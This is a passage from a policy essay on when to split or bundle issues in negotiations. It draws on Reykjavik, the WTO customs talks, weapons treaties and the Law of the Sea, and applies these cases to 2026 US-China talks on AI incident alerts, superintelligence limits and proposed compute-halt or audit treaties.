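*The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton 2006) reports that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev almost agreed to abolish nuclear weapons at their summit in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev offered to halve long-range weapons and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return, he wanted both sides to stay in the 1972 treaty on missile defence for ten more years, and he wanted Reagan to confine the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned shield against missiles, to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the two men left without any agreement, even on the European missiles, where they were close. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, which the U.S. State Department has published, Reagan later complained that Moscow was insisting on a single package aimed at "killing" the shield.

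Politburo notes from 30 October, eighteen days after the summit, show that Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's formula for research on the shield, the issue that had blocked agreement. But the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan, and Washington was retreating from what he had discussed in Iceland.

In February 1987, prominent Americans including Henry Kissinger visited Moscow and told Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, that progress would be impossible unless the two sides negotiated the issues separately. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev made the same case in a memorandum on 25 February. His reasons had more to do with American politics than with Soviet security, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019). He argued that Moscow had to sign something smaller soon if it hoped to sign a treaty on long-range weapons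 before Reagan left office, and that a dramatic offer would distract Europeans from the nuclear tests the Soviet Union was about to resume. The Politburo agreed to "untie the package" on 26 February, and Gorbachev announced the decision two days later.

Gorbachev also had less reason to tie a missile deal to limits on the American missile shield, because he no longer feared the shield as much. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, describe how Soviet scientists who doubted that the shield could work had helped to calm his fear of it.

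The two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, less than ten months after the Politburo's decision. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the United States destroyed 846. It lasted until August 2019.

Untying the package had disadvantages for the Soviet Union. At Reykjavik, Soviet negotiators had accepted American terms on intermediate-range missiles, including leaving British and French weapons out of the count, but only as part of a compromise that also limited the shield. When Gorbachev untied the package, he left those concessions on the table without getting the limits in return. In April 1987, while Akhromeyev was out of the room, he also agreed to include the Oka, a new missile tested to a range of only 400 kilometres although the treaty's lower limit was 500. The Soviet Union later scrapped 239 of them. The concession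 was smaller than it looked, because an internal Soviet paper put the true range at up to 600 kilometres, but it angered the military. Yakovlev's larger hope also failed. Gorbachev signed the treaty on long-range weapons only in July 1991, with Reagan's successor, and it put no limits on missile defence.

Savranskaya and Blanton nevertheless call the INF Treaty "a towering achievement", and Gorbachev's supporters in the military valued it because it removed the American missiles they feared most. The Soviet Union probably gained from the split even though it made more than half of the concessions.

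### Customs rules and the Doha Round

Trade facilitation means simplifying the paperwork and procedures that delay goods at borders. The World Trade Organization (WTO) first took it up as a separate subject in 1996. Few governments objected to the aim, yet a binding agreement did not enter into force until 2017. Neufeld (2014), in *The Long and Winding Road*, recounts most of that history from inside the WTO's secretariat.

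Governments had grouped customs procedures with three more contentious subjects: investment, competition and transparency in government purchasing. Several members insisted on treating all four together. Neufeld writes that they accepted the risk that progress on one issue might be blocked to win concessions on another, or even saw it as a bargaining chip. A ministerial meeting in Cancún collapsed in September 2003, partly because ministers could not agree what to do with the four subjects. In July 2004 governments added customs procedures to the Doha Round and left out the other three. During the talks on the terms for including customs, a group of poorer countries had proposed that no customs agreement should take effect until members finished unrelated rules for determining where a product was made.

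Customs procedures were now part of an even larger package. When the round missed another deadline in 2006, the WTO's head suspended all negotiations for about half a year, including those that were going well. The round stalled again in 2008 over a farm dispute between India and the United States. According to the Asian Development Bank Institute's *Back on track?*, the idea of an early harvest emerged after several attempts to revive the round had failed.

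Splitting off an issue doesn't resolve the disputes within it, and Neufeld warns against blaming the package for every delay. The first full draft of the customs agreement, in December 2009, contained about 1,700 square brackets, each marking disputed words, and the number rose to 2,200 before it fell. At least half of the negotiating time went on how to treat poorer countries, which feared taking on obligations they couldn't afford. The negotiators solved that problem within the customs agreement itself by tying each country's obligations to its capacity, one measure at a time.

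Ministers adopted the agreement in Bali in December 2013, together with a few decisions on farming, cotton and development, replacing a large package with a small one. The decision that mattered most to India shielded public food stockpiles, for which governments buy crops at fixed prices, from legal challenge while members tried to agree on a permanent solution by December 2017.

In July 2014 India refused to approve the legal step that would bring the customs agreement into force unless members found a permanent solution on stockpiles by the end of the year, and the members missed their 31 July deadline. According to an answer in the Parliament of India, the worry was that richer countries would ignore everything else once the customs agreement took effect. The economist Alan Matthews, in CAP Reform's *WTO failure on trade facilitation agreement puts question mark over Doha timeline*, called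 this "very poor negotiating tactics". He noted that India had alienated potential allies and, to his knowledge, had offered no proposals of its own. The World Economic Forum's *What does the new WTO agreement mean for trade?* (2015) reports that members decided to go ahead on 27 November, after confirming that the protection for stockpiles would last until they agreed on something permanent. The agreement took effect on 22 February 2017, when two-thirds of the members had ratified it. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Agreement on Trade Facilitation* describes it as the first multilateral trade agreement concluded since the WTO was created in 1995.

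India's worry was reasonable even if its tactics were poor. Suppose the customs agreement was worth 3 to the rich exporters and 1 to India, while new rules on food stocks would leave the exporters 2 worse off and India 4 better off. If governments settle both together, the exporters gain 1 and India gains 5. If they sign the customs agreement alone first, the exporters have no reason to accept the rules on food stocks, and India is left with 1. Members did miss the December 2017 date for a permanent solution on food stocks, and they never completed the rest of the round.

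Observers disagreed about how to handle the remaining issues. Dee (2013) argued that governments should use the success in Bali to return to the single undertaking. The WTO's director-general called farming, industrial tariffs and services "interconnected", and Corporate Compliance Insights points out that this makes them difficult to settle separately. Matthews thought the stockpile question might also need a broad agreement, since India was asking for more freedom to subsidise and had nothing to give in return within that issue. An issue on which only one side wants a change is a bad candidate for separate talks.

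### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

Diplomats in Geneva spent much of the 1960s discussing chemical and biological weapons together, because the 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned the use of both in war. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. Armies thought biological weapons were unreliable, but several held large stocks of chemical weapons that they regarded as a deterrent. The Soviet Union and many non-aligned countries objected that a separate treaty would remove the pressure to ban chemical weapons. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and backed the British approach, and the Soviet Union accepted it in March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

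The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons but provides no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member can block action. The parties also promised to keep negotiating in good faith on chemical weapons, and they did so for two decades. During the talks, in the 1980s, Iraq killed thousands of Iranians and Iraqi Kurds with gas. In January 1993 governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which set up a permanent organisation whose inspectors visit declared plants.

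The Soviet Union was one of the three governments chosen to hold the official copies of the biological convention, yet it secretly built a very large biological weapons programme after signing it. An accidental release of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Talks on adding inspections to the convention ran from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

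It is hard to say how much of this the split caused. Had the two subjects stayed together, there would probably have been no ban on either in 1972, and the Soviet programme would have broken no treaty. A joint treaty in 1993 might have covered biological weapons with inspections, though these are harder to inspect for, since the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon. The split did clearly reduce governments' bargaining power, because by the time they tried to add inspections to the biological convention, they had nothing left to trade for them.

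### The Law of the Sea and its repair

The United Nations conference that wrote the Law of the Sea Convention between 1973 and 1982 covered fishing, pollution, coastal zones, navigation and mining on the ocean floor. Governments had to accept the result whole, with only the reservations the text allowed. *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (Sebenius, 1984) calls the central trade navigation for nodules. Naval powers would get secure passage through straits, and poorer countries would get a share of the metal-bearing lumps on the deep seabed.

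The United States voted against the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in April 1982. The Reagan administration objected to the seabed mining chapter, which limited production, required companies to sell their technology and set up an international mining enterprise. It liked most of the rest, and in March 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would follow the convention's rules on traditional uses of the sea, including navigation, as existing international law. The American navy therefore got much of what the package offered without the United States accepting the mining rules. Linking issues gives no leverage over a party that can get the part it wants most without accepting the rest.

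By November 1993 sixty states had ratified, enough for the convention to take effect a year later. Almost none of them was a large industrial economy, and those were the states expected to finance the seabed organisation and supply its miners. In July 1994 the United Nations General Assembly adopted an agreement that rewrote only the mining chapter. It dropped the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology, and guaranteed the largest economy a seat on the organisation's council. Germany, Japan, France and Britain joined within a few years. The US Senate has still not given its consent.

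The poorer countries lost most of what they had won on mining, and everyone waited twelve years. The repair was possible partly because commercial mining turned out to be much further off than people had expected in the 1970s. As with Reagan's missile shield, the disputed issue became easier to give up once it seemed less valuable.

### What the cases can't show, and who drops issues in practice

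These four cases are well known because each had a dramatic failure or rescue. They aren't a random sample of the packages governments have negotiated, so they can't show how often splitting works. Negotiators usually split a package after it has stalled, and they take out the part closest to agreement, so the success of customs rules is weak evidence of how a harder issue would have done alone. A list of famous splits also leaves out talks in which someone proposed a split, the others refused, and the whole package then passed. The cases also can't show that the split caused the agreement. Gorbachev wanted arms cuts for economic reasons and might have found another way to get them. The cases do establish that each way of failing can happen, and roughly how much is lost when it does.

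Systematic evidence is scarce, but climate talks provide some. McKibben (2014), in *To Link or Not to Link?*, recorded what governments said in the webcasts of the United Nations climate conferences in Bali in 2007 and Copenhagen in 2009. The study counted a government as adding an issue if it proposed a new topic or working group, and as subtracting one if it asked to drop a topic or move it elsewhere. Sierra Leone, for example, wanted to bring in the enforcement of forest law, while Brazil wanted to leave carbon capture to later conferences. Governments tried to add issues about twice as often as they tried to subtract them, in about 21 per cent of the observations compared with about 11 per cent.

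McKibben also found that states behaved differently when they valued the issues on an agenda very differently and so had more to trade. Poor states vulnerable to climate change, which would suffer most from failure, became less likely to add issues, presumably because they saw no need. States with high emissions, which would have to pay the most under an agreement, became more likely to subtract issues. The agenda made no significant difference for states with low emissions.

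A government that asks to take an issue out of the talks may be trying to rescue them, as the Americans in Moscow were, or it may be trying to remove the concession that would have made an expensive agreement acceptable to others. The evidence covers only two climate conferences, and McKibben assigned each state's position by whether the existing climate treaties class it as rich or poor, a measure McKibben calls coarse. When a government proposes a split, it is sensible to ask whether that government would sign what remains.

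### Signs that a package needs splitting

The most obvious sign is that one issue has blocked several rounds without anyone offering new terms on it. That alone is not enough, since the blocked issue may be what pays for the others. A negotiator has stronger grounds for taking an issue out when several of these are also true:

- Nobody can write down what would count as a breach of the disputed rule, or how anyone would notice one.
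- Every party whose consent matters would still gain from the remaining issues, at the terms now on the table.
- The party that insists on the tie will not name the terms on which it would drop it.
- The disputed issue is losing value for the party that clings to it.

The remaining-gain test is the one most worth quantifying, even roughly. Intermediate-range missiles would have passed it in 1987, when both sides wanted a treaty on them alone. Food stockpiles would have failed it, because exporters gained nothing from changing the stockpiling rules.

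A party that gives up a link between issues can ask for protection against ending up worse off. The protection for food stocks gave India this, and it remained in force even after members missed the deadline for a permanent solution. The promise to continue negotiating on chemical weapons did much less, because no one lost anything by negotiating slowly.

### Which AI issues could stand alone

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have already begun to split their agenda. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 10 November that, besides the incident channel, Washington expects an exchange of good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Tariffs are going to a separate "Board of Trade", which is to agree cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The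 ratings below are judgements that apply the tests above to the main AI issues between the two countries.

| Issue | Is there a workable definition? | Can the other side check? | Could it stand alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts about serious incidents | Nearly; some US state laws already define reportable incidents | Only when the damage becomes visible | Yes |
| Exchange of testing methods | It needs little | Yes, each side sees what it receives | Yes |
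| Human control of military decisions | Not beyond a general phrase | Hardly | As a statement only |
| Limit on computing used in training | Yes, a number of operations | Partly at declared sites, poorly elsewhere | No, it costs both sides too much |
| Licences for advanced chips | Yes, by performance | Largely, through sellers' records, though smugglers evade them | No, it is what Washington has to trade |
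| Ban on superintelligence | No | No | No |

Incident alerts are the easiest issue to split off. Each government would want to know quickly that an attack on its networks came from a runaway AI system and was not ordered by the other government. Neither would gain much leverage by withholding alerts, because doing so would increase its own risk of a misunderstanding, so separating alerts from the larger talks gives up little. The main task is defining which incidents count. A rule limited to incidents that cause deaths would not have covered July's break-in at Hugging Face.

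A ban on superintelligence is the issue most likely to sink a package. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but researchers usually use the phrase for a system that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. A ban would cover today's chatbots under the leaders' meaning but might cover no existing system under the researchers'. Negotiators who want to restrain such systems could instead propose a limit on training compute, which can at least be stated as a number. They would still have to package that limit with inspections and something of value to whichever side fears falling behind.

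Human control of military decisions resembles the biological weapons ban in that both governments give up little by promising it and cannot verify each other's compliance. A separate declaration is therefore easy to get, and it may be worth having as a standard that officers on both sides can cite. But neither government should make a concession elsewhere to get it or relax its own precautions because of it.

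The hardest decision is whether to split off chips. If Beijing makes every AI rule depend on access to American chips, it risks repeating Reykjavik, where one demand kept both sides from agreements they wanted. If it drops the demand, it will probably get nothing in return, as Gorbachev got nothing on missile defence. It might do better to ask for temporary protection, as India got, with Washington agreeing not to tighten its export controls further while talks on the larger package continue. That would limit the United States' freedom of action somewhat, and Washington might not agree to it after the extension of the controls on 16 November.

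In Congress, the shutdown duty in Lieu's bill could reasonably be split off from the wider negotiations, because a regulator can define it and test it with a drill. A rule that applies only once a model reaches a dangerous capability is harder to split off, because quick tests may not settle whether a model has reached it, as Anthropic has found with biological knowledge. Legislators could pass the shutdown and reporting duties now and leave capability triggers until the tests improve. The override of state laws should stay tied to the duty of care. If legislators passed the override alone, supporters of regulation would lose their bargaining leverage, as India feared it would once the customs agreement took effect.

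## Choosing which issue to settle first

The United States and China could bring incident alerts into force years before they agree on a limit on computing. Signing an agreement on alerts first would give both governments an early benefit, but it would also make the later talks either easier or harder.

### Easy issues first or hard issues first

Starting with an easy issue gives officials a reason to meet. Two governments need named contacts, agreed translations and a secure line before they can discuss anything as delicate as inspections, and a modest agreement can supply these. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on a direct communications link, the "hotline", on 20 June 1963, and a treaty limiting nuclear tests about six weeks later. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 may explain both agreements, so their order is weak evidence that the first helped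 produce the second.

A first agreement also lets each side watch the other comply, but they learn less if there was little temptation to cheat. Starting with the easiest issues therefore builds trust slowly, even though it builds contacts quickly. Suppose Washington thinks there is an even chance that Beijing is reliable, meaning that it always keeps its promises. If a rule is so easy to follow that an unreliable government would keep it 90 per cent of the time, a period of compliance raises Washington's estimate only from 50 to about 53 per cent. If an unreliable government would keep the rule only 30 per cent of the time, the same period of compliance raises the estimate to about 77 per cent.

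Negotiators who prefer to start with the hard issue worry about what they will have left to offer. If the other side would accept a painful deal in order to get the easy one, signing the easy one first removes that incentive. India feared this when it held up the WTO's customs agreement. These negotiators also worry that a small success lowers the pressure to continue, because leaders can point to it when voters ask what they have done.

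The size of the early gain matters as much as its effect on later talks. As a rough calculation, suppose a full agreement is worth 10 and the parties have an even chance of getting all of it as a package, for an expected value of 5. If the easy part alone is worth 4, signing it first is better as long as the chance of settling the rest stays above one in six. If the easy part is worth only 1, that chance has to stay above 44 per cent, so even a slight loss of pressure makes signing early a mistake.

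### How the agenda changes the outcome

Economists have modelled the order of talks since at least 1990, when Chaim Fershtman published *The Importance of the Agenda in Bargaining*. In that model, two parties settle two issues one after the other, and neither agreement takes effect until both are settled. Fershtman found that if the parties value the issues identically, the order changes who gets how much but not the total. If they have opposite priorities, the party that moves first prefers to open with the issue it cares less about, and the result wastes some of the surplus. Roman Inderst showed in 2000 that parties who are free to make any offer choose to bargain over everything at once.

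Tiedemann (2009), in *One Thing at a Time*, revisited the problem and reached a more favorable conclusion about settling issues in turn. Two parties, A and B, again divide two issues, and the agreements take effect only together. A gives the first issue a weight of *w*, between one half and 1, and the second a weight of 1 − *w*. B's weights are reversed. The parties take turns making offers, and each refusal delays agreement by a round, which multiplies both parties' eventual gains by *d*.

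Suppose they may discuss only one issue at a time and each starts with its favourite. A opens by asking for the whole of the first issue. B can agree, although it gets nothing from that issue, because A cannot benefit until they have also settled the second. A now has a lot to lose from delay and little to gain from the second issue, so B can claim all of it. Each side ends up with its favourite, worth *w*, which gives them the highest possible combined value.

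If A can propose a package, it uses its first move to take more. A gets *w*/(*w* + *d* − *wd*), and B gets *d* times that. With *w* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.5, A gets 0.89 and B gets 0.44, compared with 0.8 each if they settle the issues in turn. Whoever moves first therefore wants a package. But if the two sides agree on a procedure before they know who will move first, and each is equally likely to, both expect 0.67 from a package and 0.8 from separate talks. In general, both should prefer separate talks unless one side's chance of moving first exceeds *w*.

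Tiedemann found one exception, when the parties are patient and have similar priorities (*d* above roughly 0.82 and *w* below roughly 0.65). With *w* = 0.58 and *d* = 0.9, A does better by opening with the issue it cares less about. A gives B 83 per cent of that issue, and B then concedes 89 per cent of the other because it is so eager for the deal to take effect. A gets 0.59 and B 0.53, so the total falls from a possible 1.16 to about 1.11. Governments may often meet these conditions, because they can wait for years and tend to care about the same things, but the loss in the example is only about 4 per cent.

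In the models of Fatima and colleagues, packages were better for both sides, so theorists do not agree on a single best procedure. Tiedemann's result also assumes two parties with complete information and exactly reversed priorities. Its most useful lesson is that a party can safely give way on the first issue only if the other gets nothing until the second is settled. An early harvest, in which some issues take effect before the rest are settled, removes that protection, because a party that already has what it most wanted has no reason to hurry. Negotiators can therefore discuss issues in any convenient order, as long as they agree in advance that the issues they trade against each other will take effect on the same day.

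Some issues are not ready to be settled. For example, inspectors cannot yet measure computing reliably, so a rule that depends on such measurements may be years away. In *Delays and Partial Agreements in Multi-Issue Bargaining* (2013), Avidit Acharya and Juan Ortner studied bargaining over two issues, one of which becomes available only at a future date. They found that parties may settle part of today's issue and keep the rest to trade against the future one.

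An example shows why this can be worthwhile. Suppose today's issue is worth 4 to A and 2 to B, the future issue is worth 2 to A and 4 to B, and anything that arrives at the future date is worth 90% of what it would be worth today. The sides split any single issue in half, and divide issues they negotiate together by Nash's rule.

| What they do with today's issue | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
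| Settle all of it now, in equal halves | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Leave all of it until the future date | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Give A half now and keep half to trade later | 3.8 | 3.6 |

If the parties settle everything now, B gets half of an issue that A values more, and A later gets half of an issue that B values more. Waiting lets each side take the issue it values more but delays A's benefit. In the last row, A gets half of today's issue immediately, and the half they keep is still enough to exchange for the future issue. B would probably ask for a share of A's extra 0.2.

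Bundling also works better when negotiators have not already made concessions, as the Valencia experiment suggested. Most participants in it opened with single items and turned to packages too late. A negotiator who wants an early agreement should choose an issue that the later package does not need.

### The partial test ban and the ban that came 33 years later

In October 1958, American, British and Soviet negotiators began talks on ending all nuclear tests, but the talks stalled over inspections for underground tests. They eventually reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, an option that had been available early on. Eisenhower proposed banning only atmospheric tests in April 1959, and Khrushchev refused. The Americans and British offered a partial ban again in August 1962, and the Soviet Union refused again.

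Khrushchev changed his mind in July 1963. Negotiators in Moscow then finished the text in less than two weeks, and the three governments signed it on 5 August. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It took effect that October, after the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The preamble committed the signatories to keep negotiating towards an end to all tests.

The partial ban removed most of the radioactive fallout from testing, and with it much of the public pressure to go further. Parents who had worried about strontium in their children's milk had less reason to march against underground tests in Nevada. The ban also made the next step harder because the US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty only on conditions, one of which was a vigorous programme of underground tests. To win support at home for the easy agreement, the US government therefore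 promised to continue the activity that the hard agreement was meant to stop. The United States carried out about 700 more tests and the Soviet Union nearly 500, almost all of them underground.

Holding out for a full ban would not necessarily have been better. Talks on one had failed for nearly five years, and the gap between three inspections a year and seven was only the most visible disagreement. In terms of the earlier calculation, the easy part was large, because the partial ban ended atmospheric testing by the three powers, although France continued until 1974 and China until 1980. That was probably worth even a sharp fall in the chance of a full ban.

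The full ban eventually came partly through a bargain in a different negotiation. In 1995 the members of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely. The nuclear powers wanted the extension, and the decisions that accompanied it included a commitment to finish a comprehensive test ban by 1996. The Cold War had also ended, and Moscow and Washington had already stopped testing. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996.

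The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it first. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and nine of the 44 ratifications were missing after Russia withdrew its own in 2023. Most states have nevertheless behaved as if the treaty applied. In the two decades after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, North Korea was the only country to test openly.

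The two treaties suggest that a promise to continue negotiating does little to protect the harder issue. The 1963 signatories made such a promise and kept testing for another three decades without breaking any rule. Gorbachev did better with missiles, since the treaty on long-range weapons followed the smaller one in less than four years, but by then both sides wanted it for reasons of their own.

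### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China began bargaining over chips before they agreed anything about AI safety. By the time Trump visited Beijing in May, the United States had eased some export controls, including those on Nvidia's H200, while keeping strict limits on the most advanced chips. China had suspended its controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes these steps as part of a six-month effort to calm the trade conflict. Releasing older chips while holding back the best ones resembles the partial settlement in Acharya and Ortner's model, though Washington has not said that it is keeping the rest to trade for an AI agreement.

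Xi came to Washington in September and urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The White House announced a small agreement in a fact sheet on 25 September. It included a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent had focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

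Both governments confirmed the channel the next day. They also agreed to speed up work on communications in a military crisis, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts quoted there saw no major breakthrough but valued the working groups, and this reasoning is the usual argument for starting with easy issues.

The small step did not immediately lead to a larger one. By 2 October, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), the president had turned down appeals for more cooperation with Beijing. On 10 November Bessent was still saying that the coming summit would "advance" the dialogue.

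Six days later, the Commerce Department unilaterally tightened the chip controls, the hardest issue, three days before the US president was to discuss easier ones. The new rules covered overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China could retaliate by letting its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire later in the month.

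Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both thought it good to set at least some minimum limits on super intelligence. When asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's Hong Kong report of the interview, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. He also told Fox News that the two countries would work together on reasonable rules, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN in *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*.

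On 20 November Trump went further, saying at the White House that "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". He gave no details of their content, timetable or method. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called the announcement a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. On the same day Bessent told CNBC about the understanding on military decisions.

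### What each government put in writing

The most detailed published account of the Shenzhen meeting is a Chinese one, the Xinhua report *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026). It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control, and Trump as wanting closer cooperation on farm products, energy and superintelligence. The only agreement it records between the two sides is on an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

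The press has sometimes read more into this. Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times that, according to the Chinese account, both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI. Xinhua presents those pledges as each leader's own remarks, which is weaker than a joint undertaking. The White House said in September that both governments would call the technology "super intelligence", but in the Xinhua report only Trump uses that term, and Xi uses the ordinary Chinese word for artificial intelligence.

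| Subject | Published by a government | Said by an official to the press |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Announced by both in September | Bessent, 10 November: for alerts about serious incidents |
| Dialogue on super intelligence | White House, September: next meeting by November | Bessent, 10 November: Shenzhen would advance it |
| Keeping AI under human control | China, 19 November, as Xi's view | Bessent, 10 November: an aim of the exchanges on good practice |
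| Minimum limits, or "joint guardrails" | Absent from the Chinese account | Trump, 19 and 20 November, without definitions |
| Humans in military decisions | In no written statement, according to VOA | Bessent, 20 November |

The White House published a page on the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026), on 20 November. Some days later, VOA found that no written statement contained the military understanding. The leaders could issue a joint text when they wanted to, as they showed when China, Russia and the United States released a declaration on reducing nuclear risks on the day of the Shenzhen meeting (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). The lack of a similar text on AI therefore probably reflects the state of the talks more than a shortage of time.

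Bessent described the military understanding in two ways in the same interview, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might allow that drone to act alone in an operation that a general had launched. Udinmwen notes that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough.

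Biden and Xi reached a narrower but firmer agreement in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, would decide on the use of nuclear weapons, after months of reported Chinese resistance, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). The White House included that commitment in its written account of the meeting. The 2026 understanding covers far more decisions, but neither government has published wording that the other could cite.

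There is also no public sign that the dialogue has met. The White House had promised a meeting by November, but neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor the later reports by KJZZ and VOA mention one. Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may count the summit itself. Two months after the leaders announced it, the part of the agenda that should have been easiest had produced no published list of incidents and no named contact points.

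### What the order has achieved so far

Trump's position moved during the autumn, from reluctance in September to "joint guardrails" in November. The September agreement may have created momentum for this shift, but other events in the same weeks could also explain it. KJZZ links the announcement to growing technology outages in the United States, which led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. His party had also just lost the midterm elections. Zhu Feng, who heads the School of International Studies at Nanjing University, told Bloomberg that summits were unlikely to change the relationship substantively.

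The chip controls fit neither approach neatly. If Washington was withholding advanced chips to trade them for a later agreement, tighter rules in November gave it more to offer. But Trump said on 20 November that he wanted China to have only older chips and that he would accept selling it none. According to Global Times, Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. If he is right, Washington would not trade the chips for an agreement, and Beijing would be mistaken to make concessions on safety in the hope of getting them.

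A concession held back for later can also lose value. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s because it is building its own chips, though he thinks its industry is many years behind. If he is right about the orders, a licence for older chips may win little in return by the time inspections are ready. Access to rented computing abroad may keep its value for longer, since Beijing objected to losing it. Washington would have to decide soon whether it ever intends to trade either one.

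The incident channel was still a sensible place to start, because neither side was going to trade it for a limit on computing. The danger is that leaders will treat announcing the channel as enough. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where the most useful step they could take on this issue is to publish what counts as an incident and how quickly each side must report one. Each would learn more about the other from three months of following precise reporting rules than from another general statement.

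### Draft agreements that start with a halt and drafts that start with tests

People who fear that AI could escape human control often reject this order. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that puts the hardest obligation first. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. It would also register and monitor clusters of more than about 16 top-end chips and prohibit research that moves towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI systems. MIRI concedes the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

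In an essay in Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, gives the main reason for hurrying. Miotti argues that a halt is enforceable today because one company in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, one Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and large data centres are visible from space. Miotti expects better algorithms and smaller hardware to change this, perhaps within a few years, until nobody could monitor a ban. If so, the longer governments spend settling easier issues first, the harder a ban will be to enforce.

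The size of the effect depends on how fast algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take under 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. Inspectors who could detect the larger training run by its electricity use might miss the smaller one. If the agreement set its limit as a fixed number, the parties would also have to negotiate a lower one each year to restrain the same abilities.

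*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) takes the other approach. It reviews earlier proposals and then outlines its own treaty, under which developers above a computing threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. Training would continue by default, but a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the results showed an unacceptable risk.

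| | Starts with a halt (MIRI) | Starts with audits (Scholefield and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What states accept on the first day | A ban on training far below present levels | Outside checks on the largest runs |
| Who has to prove something | Whoever wants to resume | Whoever wants to stop a model |
| What has to work at once | Tracking of chips, and inspections that can detect secret training | Tests whose results both sides accept |
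| Main way it fails | The leading states never sign | Auditors find danger and governments refuse to pause |

The two designs postpone different disputes. MIRI's draft requires the painful concession at the start, before either leader has seen the other comply with anything. The audit treaty looks easier, but its power to order a pause requires the same concession. A government that would never let foreign officials stop its best laboratory will either refuse the clause or sign it expecting to ignore it. Negotiators should ask about that power first, even if they plan for it to be used last, because a treaty with audits and no agreed consequence would be close to the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described.

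The September declaration by 22 political leaders also began with testing and incident reports, but neither the United States nor China signed it. Starting with modest demands does not guarantee that the most important states will agree.

Miotti's argument about the closing window is much stronger for some obligations than for others. Testing methods can improve at any time, and an incident rule will work as well in 2029 as now. But inspectors cannot easily reconstruct records of who owns which chips once owners have resold the chips and spread them across many sites. Both kinds of treaty need those records, and a government gives up much less by declaring chips than by forgoing a training run. Declaring them does reveal military capacity, a real objection for both Washington and Beijing. Still, a register of large clusters is the one item that supporters of either order should want early,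 and so far neither government has publicly put it on the agenda of their dialogue.

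## Deepening a commitment in steps

A register of large data centres could begin with the largest sites and add smaller ones each year. Negotiators would then tighten one obligation over time instead of moving from one issue to the next. A government that refuses to disclose all its sites at once may agree to disclose a few. The later steps will happen only if each side still has a reason to take them when they fall due.

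### Why small steps can hold when one large step cannot

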